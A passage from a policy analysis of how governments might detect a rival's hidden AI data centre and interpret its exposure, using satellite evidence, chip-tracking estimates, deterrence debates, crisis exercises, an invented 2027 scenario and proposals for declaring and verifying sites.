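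Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger ones would be difficult to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 catalogue of verification methods, puts the power needed for 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW. Horinger, one of China's largest known AI data centres, has a computing capacity between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, so a site as capable could in principle exist without outsiders knowing.

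Chip records provide a separate upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. That figure is a rough limit, and a very generous one, because it assumes that all the missing chips are in one place.

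These are estimates of size, not of the probability that a search would find a given site. An official needs that probability to judge how reassuring an empty search is. Suppose the official thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival has a hidden site, and a search then finds no sign of one.

| Chance that the search would have found a hidden site | Chance that there is one after the search finds nothing |
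|---|---|
| 90% | 2% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 10% | 18% |

The official can nearly stop worrying in the first case, but the search has hardly changed anything in the last. Published research does not yet show which case best describes a site that a government is determined to hide.

Combining methods should raise the chance of detection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using satellite and infrared images to pick out suspicious sites for inspectors to visit. It also warns that developers are getting better at training AI across many smaller clusters, which would be harder to find this way. Whistleblowers and records tracking each chip from the factory could still expose such a project, because neither depends on recognising a large building.

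### The military site near Beijing

In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that China was building a military complex 30 kilometres south-west of Beijing. Satellite images from Planet Labs showed a construction site of about 6 square kilometres (Construction Briefing, *China embarks on construction of vast new military complex*, 2025). According to Straight Arrow News' *China building military base 10x larger than the Pentagon*, intelligence officers believed it could be a bunker for the Chinese military in a nuclear war.

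Joe Webster later suggested another possibility in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, which is that the complex could hide a data centre for developing artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work, or AGI). Webster is a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, but wrote the post in a personal capacity. He mentions in it that he had also discussed the site on a podcast, apparently War on the Rocks' *Will Slow and Steady Win the AI Race with China?*, released in August 2025.

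Webster argued that the site's military role would explain heavy security and give China plausible deniability. The complex has plenty of room for a large data centre and could expand, and a nearby lake could provide cooling and partly mask the heat. He also argued that a developer of AGI would want one enormous site, because chips take longer to exchange data when they are far apart.

He wrote that there was "no public evidence of large-scale AI computing facilities at this time", and he described his own check for signs of a data centre as preliminary and non-specialist. He thought the complex probably does serve as a command centre, whatever else it might contain.

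| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| China is building something very large near Beijing | Satellite images |
| Some of the construction is underground | Signs of digging, according to the Financial Times report as Webster describes it |
| It is a military command centre, perhaps a wartime bunker | The judgment of current and former American officials |
| It may hide an AGI data centre | Webster's argument from the site's size, security and surroundings |

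The images support the first claim well and the second to some extent. The officials added the third, perhaps using intelligence they did not publish. Webster added the fourth, but the features he cites are about as likely without a data centre as with one. Suppose 95% of military complexes that hide an AI data centre have heavy security and underground construction, as do 90% of large command bunkers that don't. The likelihood ratio would be about 1.06, so seeing these features should barely change anyone's estimate of whether a site hides a data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that some other detection methods may also be unable to tell a data centre from other underground construction.

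Some other steps are also weaker than they look. Webster compares the complex, at about 1,500 acres, with a planned Meta data centre in Louisiana that he puts at about 92 acres. But the Federation of American Scientists describes the Meta site as almost the size of Manhattan, so his figure may cover only the buildings. The argument for a single enormous site is also weaker now that training across several clusters is becoming more practical.

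The supply of chips is another constraint. Webster writes of training with hundreds of thousands or even millions of chips. Cottier and Bye cite an estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. A secret site with 500,000 of them would have taken more than half. China has other chips too, so this doesn't rule out Webster's idea, but it would be hard to divert so many without leaving a noticeable gap in the sales and deployment figures.

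The lack of visible evidence also counts modestly against the idea. Hundreds of thousands of chips need hundreds of megawatts of power, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* notes that the massive chillers at such sites are hard to hide. Webster anticipates this objection, arguing that China would try to conceal evidence of any covert programme. That is reasonable, so finding nothing should lower the estimate less than it otherwise would. But finding nothing can't raise the estimate, because a complex with no AI data centre would also show no sign of one.

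The images therefore don't rule out Webster's suggestion, but they give almost no reason to believe it. Evidence of large chip deliveries or a power connection of several hundred megawatts would make it much more plausible that the complex contains a data centre. Outsiders would probably need documents or testimony from somebody who had worked there to learn that the data centre was for AGI.

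## How the exposure of a hidden AI cluster would be read

No government is publicly known to have exposed a rival's hidden AI cluster, and almost nothing supports the suggestion that the military complex near Beijing contains one. The evidence on how leaders would react is therefore indirect, and comes from experts' arguments, exercises built on invented crises, and inferences from the archives, experiments and discoveries described earlier. The experts' arguments about AI are mostly untested, and the archives show how real leaders responded to brigades and radars rather than to AI clusters.

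### What strategists expect rivals to do

Much of the argument is about *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They expect that no superpower would let a rival build superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work), because a state with sole control of it might dominate all the others. The threatened state would sabotage the project before it succeeded, with cyberattacks or even missiles. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

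A state can only sabotage a project it has found. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that the most advanced AI needs data centres so large and hot that states can't easily put them underground. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that some aircraft carriers' reactors generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state may be able to power a large cluster covertly. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines the seabed as another hiding place, though it is unclear whether anyone could build an underwater site big enough to train a leading model.

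Hendrycks and Khoja also come close to saying how leaders should read concealment. They would see "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions" if a state hardens its AI projects against sabotage and rejects transparency and talks, even after its opponent has escalated in stages. This assumes that a belligerent state is much more likely than a peaceful one to behave this way. That assumption would be much too strong for a hidden site on its own, because the threat of sabotage gives peaceful states a reason to hide too. Karl Mueller's chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) lists concealment among ordinary protective measures, alongside active defences and spare capacity. Refusing to talk would be better evidence of belligerence than hiding, since a frightened state should have some interest in terms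 that would make it safer.

Critics of MAIM worry that governments will misread what they find. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines that China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud computing service and Washington wrongly concludes that China is surging ahead. American officials might then sabotage a harmless project. They could also miss a real threat, because a breakthrough in algorithms can happen without a change in the number of chips. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors.

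Hendrycks and Khoja report that *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) also warned of premature attacks based on poor intelligence. They reply that any race to superintelligence carries this danger, with or without MAIM. The two sides disagree about what to blame but agree that a government could badly misjudge a rival's project.

Leaders might also react too little. Hendrycks and Khoja report that some critics doubt whether powerful states have the foresight to act against a rival that is racing ahead. These critics include Wildeford (*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*) and Delaney (*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*). Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies and cyber commands spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks anyway. They are probably right about the agencies, but Yarhi-Milo's archival evidence gives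 little reason to assume that a president will share an agency's worries.

How alarming a cluster seems will also depend on what leaders believe about AI. James Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that even AGI is unlikely to make a state confident that it could disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival, so it would give the state only limited leverage over that rival. Miles Brundage warns there that a state might strike first if it merely believed its deterrent was about to fail. A president who agrees with Fearon has time to wait for better information about a hidden cluster. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) and Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* both recommend making countries more resilient, which could also give leaders more time to interpret ambiguous evidence.

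### What happened in crisis exercises

RAND, an American research organisation, has run exercises that come a little closer to the question. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario in which participants advise the American president. The participants first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided on a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. They then learn that a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and wants government support.

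Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about AI's threat to humanity wanted to slow China down or speed America up, while those who stressed safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with Beijing.

The exercise suggests that people given the same secret information would still disagree in familiar ways, much as Brzezinski and Vance did over Ethiopia. But it can't show how people infer intentions from a site, because the intelligence reports told the participants what China had decided.

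RAND could adapt the format to test the effect of a discovery. According to Girven, who writes about the programme, the team has run 52 two-hour sessions using nine scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player hours. That is about 13 players per session, or 700 places. If half the sessions had shown a hidden cluster in photographs and half had described it in figures, each group would have had about 350 people, more than the 165 needed to detect the average vividness effect of 0.31. Because players influence one another, they would have to write down their estimates before talking.

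*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Such an exercise would be more realistic if the players had to decide what an ambiguous building was for.

### Why a state might hide a cluster

The most alarming motive would be a bid for decisive advantage, in which a state uses AI to speed up AI research until its rivals can't catch up. An expansionist state has more use for such an advantage, but a state that fears coming second might also try for one. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not yet guide Chinese AI developers as it does Silicon Valley, which makes this motive somewhat less likely for a Chinese site.

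Any state could reasonably decide to hide some of its computers to protect them from theft or attack. Time's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a theft of intellectual property from an American company's AI data centre, and an attack on a single component that would have shut another site down for months if it had succeeded. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

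A Chinese operator might instead be evading American export controls on advanced chips. It would have to hide smuggled chips from American officials even if it used them to run a shopping website. The hidden cluster would show strong demand for computing power and little respect for American rules, but neither would be strong evidence of China's plans for the wider international order.

Commercial secrecy is even weaker evidence of a government's intentions, because a company may only be hiding its capacity from competitors. A foreign analyst could mistake the hidden cluster for a government programme, particularly in the United States, where private companies own most of the AI industry. Armed forces and spy agencies also use classified computers for ordinary work such as logistics and sorting intelligence, whatever their governments' aims.

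The table gives illustrative chances that hostile states and other states would hide a cluster, divided by their main reason for doing so.

| Main reason for hiding a cluster | Hostile states | Other states | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bid for decisive advantage | 10% | 2% | 5 |
| Protection from theft or attack | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Evasion of export controls | 10% | 8% | 1.25 |
| Commercial secrecy | 5% | 5% | 1 |
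| Ordinary military use | 10% | 8% | 1.25 |
| Any of these | 45% | 33% | 1.36 |

An observer who starts with a 30% chance that the rival is hostile should raise that estimate only to about 37% on learning that a hidden cluster exists. If documents then show that the cluster is part of a bid for decisive advantage, the estimate should rise to 68%. If they show that its owner hid it only for fear of theft, the estimate should return to 30%. On these figures, learning why the cluster is hidden matters much more than learning that it exists.

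Threats to sabotage hidden projects could make the discovery of one even less informative about whether it is dangerous. If fear of attack led 25% of each group to hide a cluster for protection, instead of 10%, the overall ratio would fall to 1.25 and the observer's estimate should rise only to 35%.

A secret enrichment plant would usually be stronger evidence of hostile intentions than a hidden AI cluster. Enrichment has civilian uses, but a government that wants only reactor fuel has less reason to hide the plant. Most governments have also promised to declare such plants to international inspectors. No treaty obliges the United States or China to declare AI clusters, so hiding one does not in itself break a promise.

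In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast nuclear technology, which has observable infrastructure and a narrow range of uses, with AI, whose military and civilian uses look almost identical. Inspectors can also measure how close uranium is to weapons grade, but counting chips is a much poorer guide to how close their owner is to a dangerous AI system.

### What the leaders had told each other in 2026

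President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks (CNAS). The two sides signed nothing on AI guardrails, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that officials held a first AI dialogue in September, while Trump was still rejecting guardrails in public.

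Xi then visited Washington. In China's account, described in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments announcing a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with another exchange in November. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

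The summit ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but its tone was warm. Trump called the meeting one of "Friendship, Strength, and Success" (*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'*, 2026). The leaders came away with personal impressions and general assurances, but they made no public promise that a hidden data centre would clearly break.

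### An exposure in spring 2027

In this invented scenario, a former cooling technician tells American officials about a large computing site in western China that local records list as a warehouse. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) counts such technicians among the many people who know about a data centre, though it treats human sources as a supplement to other evidence. Satellite images show enough cooling for about 130 MW of computers. American agencies don't know who uses them or for what. They brief the president, and three weeks later a newspaper publishes a photograph.

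The agencies would first look at the chips and the power. A building of that size could hold about 100,000 Nvidia H100s, or closer to 62,000 H100-equivalents if it used the same mix of Huawei chips as Horinger. Newer chips would raise the estimate, but both figures are less than a tenth of the estimated capacity of Colossus 2. Analysts who judge intentions from inventories would therefore probably see little change in the rival's aims. They would worry more about how many similar sites they had missed.

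The president might think first about Xi. If Xi had only made a general remark about preventing misuse, the site would not contradict it. But if he had privately said that China had no secret AI projects, the president could react as Carter did when Brezhnev gave him a false explanation for the invasion of Afghanistan.

A president who had promised American restraint and defended that promise at home might think Xi had taken advantage of it. But the president would also have a political reason to play the discovery down, because a serious accusation would make the summit look like a mistake.

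The hawkish and dovish advisers could agree about every visible fact and still interpret the cluster differently. The hawk would see secrecy and an expensive cluster that China had kept out of the talks, while the dove would see a government protecting scarce chips from spies and bombs. Mueller expects foreign audiences to find actions or words that fit their existing suspicions, which is easy when there are five plausible motives for the site. The advisers would differ most over how often a frightened government would hide such a cluster. The hawk might say 5% and the dove 40%, and better photographs of the site would not settle that disagreement.

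The public would see a grey building with rows of fans. In the experiments described earlier, adding pictures to text had a small average effect on persuasion, and this picture would not be especially frightening. People might respond more to what politicians called the site. The word "combat" probably added to the alarm over the Soviet brigade in Cuba. The White House now calls AI in general "Super Intelligence", so an official using that term could truthfully announce the discovery of a secret Super Intelligence facility even if its computers were doing something as ordinary as predicting demand for lorries.

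| Observer | Likely starting point | Evidence most likely to change their view |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agency | The number of chips and the power supply | More sites, or far better chips than expected |
| President | What Xi said in person | Proof that a specific assurance was false |
| Hawkish adviser | Existing suspicion of China | An inspection that confirms civilian use |
| Dovish adviser | China's reasons to fear theft or attack | Documents describing a bid for decisive advantage |
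| Public | The photograph and the name attached to it | A trusted independent account of what the site does |

These predictions are inferred from American and British cases and from experiments, so they could be wrong about this president and are less reliable for Xi. If China exposed a hidden American cluster, its leaders would face the same puzzle, but they would also have to decide whether a private company had acted for Washington or only for itself.

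### Which signals of restraint would still count

Current and proposed signals of restraint vary greatly in cost. They appear below in order from least to most costly for a government with hostile aims.

| Signal | Cost to a hostile government | Value as evidence after exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken assurances at a summit | Almost nothing | Very little in theory, though a trusting leader may disagree |
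| An AI dialogue and incident channel | Officials' time and some embarrassment if it ends the talks | Little, but the channel is useful for asking about the site |
| A company's delay in training a model | Perhaps weeks of progress, if work does not continue elsewhere | Little, because the hidden cluster could do the delayed work |
| Verified limits on chips or training | Lost computing power, continuing inspections and penalties for cheating | Considerable, if hidden sites can't defeat the limits |

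A hostile government would want the incident channel too, since it also has reason to avoid an accidental war. The channel is therefore weak evidence of a government's intentions, but Washington could still use it to ask what the building was before Congress demanded a response. The two governments might disagree over whether a hidden cluster is an "AI incident", so they should settle that in advance.

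A training delay can be a real sacrifice for a company, especially if its competitors keep going. Outsiders can infer less from it about the government's intentions unless the government ordered the delay or would bear the loss. They would also need some assurance that nobody had moved the work to another cluster.

Verified limits would be the most convincing signal on the list, but the United States and China have none on AI. After an exposure, the value of such limits would depend on what they covered. Suppose a country had declared 1 million H100-equivalents and hidden another 100,000. A cap on its total computing power would still cover 91% of its capacity. But if the agreement banned training runs on more than 50,000 H100-equivalents, the hidden cluster alone could break the most important rule. An observer would also have to ask whether the country had accepted the limits only because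 it could evade them, as with a missile cut by a state that has a secret weapons plant.

Under signalling theory, a leader should therefore keep some faith in verified limits and almost none in the summit assurances. Yarhi-Milo's cases suggest that a leader who liked and trusted Xi might do the opposite. Mueller expects leaders to believe a rival's actions over its words when the two conflict, which fits Carter after Afghanistan better than Chamberlain before March 1939. In this scenario, Xi's words and actions might not clearly conflict, so the president could go on believing him without having to explain the site away.

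### Alarm or one more data centre

The exposure would probably cause serious alarm if it came with strong evidence of purpose, such as orders from a state AGI programme. The president could be similarly alarmed if the site contradicted a personal promise, even if the agencies thought the site was small. Alarm would also be more likely if leaders believed that the first country to reach AGI would keep its lead, or if the public heard about the site before officials knew what it was for. Once senators had called it a superintelligence base, the president might have to respond even while privately doubting the claim.

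A president could just as easily shrug off the discovery. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide that use more than 10 MW, so one more may not seem remarkable. The September summit also included plans for more favourable tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, which a president might not want to endanger over an ambiguous site. The Bush administration kept negotiating with North Korea after learning of its help with the reactor at Al Kibar, which was far less ambiguous. A muted reaction would be most likely if the cluster was small compared with known capacity, broke no specific promise and had a plausible commercial user.

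The discovery of a single site of this size seems more likely to produce a muted private reaction, and then a louder public one, than a sudden change in the president's view of China. The earlier discoveries followed this pattern, though none involved a technology that leaders thought might put its first owner permanently ahead. Dismissing the discovery could also be a serious mistake, because a real bid for decisive advantage might look just as ordinary in overhead imagery.

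### Declaring sites, explaining them and briefing leaders

A government that wants to avoid misunderstanding should declare its large sites before anybody finds them. It can give the location, operator and power supply without revealing what the chips are computing. But this information helps attackers as well as inspectors, and Mueller warns that a state can't maximise both its protection and the vulnerability that reassures its rivals. A confidential register would at least keep the information from thieves and other states, though not from the rival who received it.

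Inspectors would also need to check that the register was complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests reviewing building designs for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do, and using suppliers' records to look for undeclared sites. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 verification mechanisms, including some aimed at covert projects. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies give military AI systems distinct hardware or safety protocols to make them easier to tell from civilian ones.

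If declaring sites became normal and reasonably safe, hiding one would be stronger evidence of hostility. Suppose this change cut the share of hostile states with hidden clusters from 45% to 24%, and the share of other states with them from 33% to 8%. The likelihood ratio would rise from 1.36 to 3, and a discovery should raise the observer's estimate that the state is hostile from 30% to 56%. Exposures would be rarer, but each would justifiably cause more alarm.

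When a rival finds an undeclared site, the owner should offer an explanation that the rival can check. Customer contracts, chip purchase records and logs of past work would be more useful than a statement that the site is peaceful. The offer should come quickly and in private, before either leader has taken a public position. A visit would help, as it did at Kumchang-ri, where inspectors found empty tunnels. But it would reveal less about a computing site, because the operator could change what the chips were doing before the inspectors arrived. A false cover story would be especially risky, because if it were exposed, the rival would have a second reason for distrust.

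Officials can prepare leaders before any hidden site is found. They could ask the president's advisers to write down how often a hostile government would hide a cluster, how often a frightened one would, and what evidence would change the advisers' minds. When a site is found, the briefing should state separately what the agencies know about its existence, size, user and purpose, with a confidence level for each. It should also compare the site with the rival's known capacity and list which commitments the site breaks and which it leaves intact.

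The president should see the photograph alongside those figures, with a note on whether it adds any facts to earlier reports. Officials should also agree on a plain name for the site, such as "undeclared data centre", before a more frightening one reaches the newspapers. If the agencies suspect the site for months before it is exposed, they should tell the president during that time, while there is still time to ask the rival about it in private.
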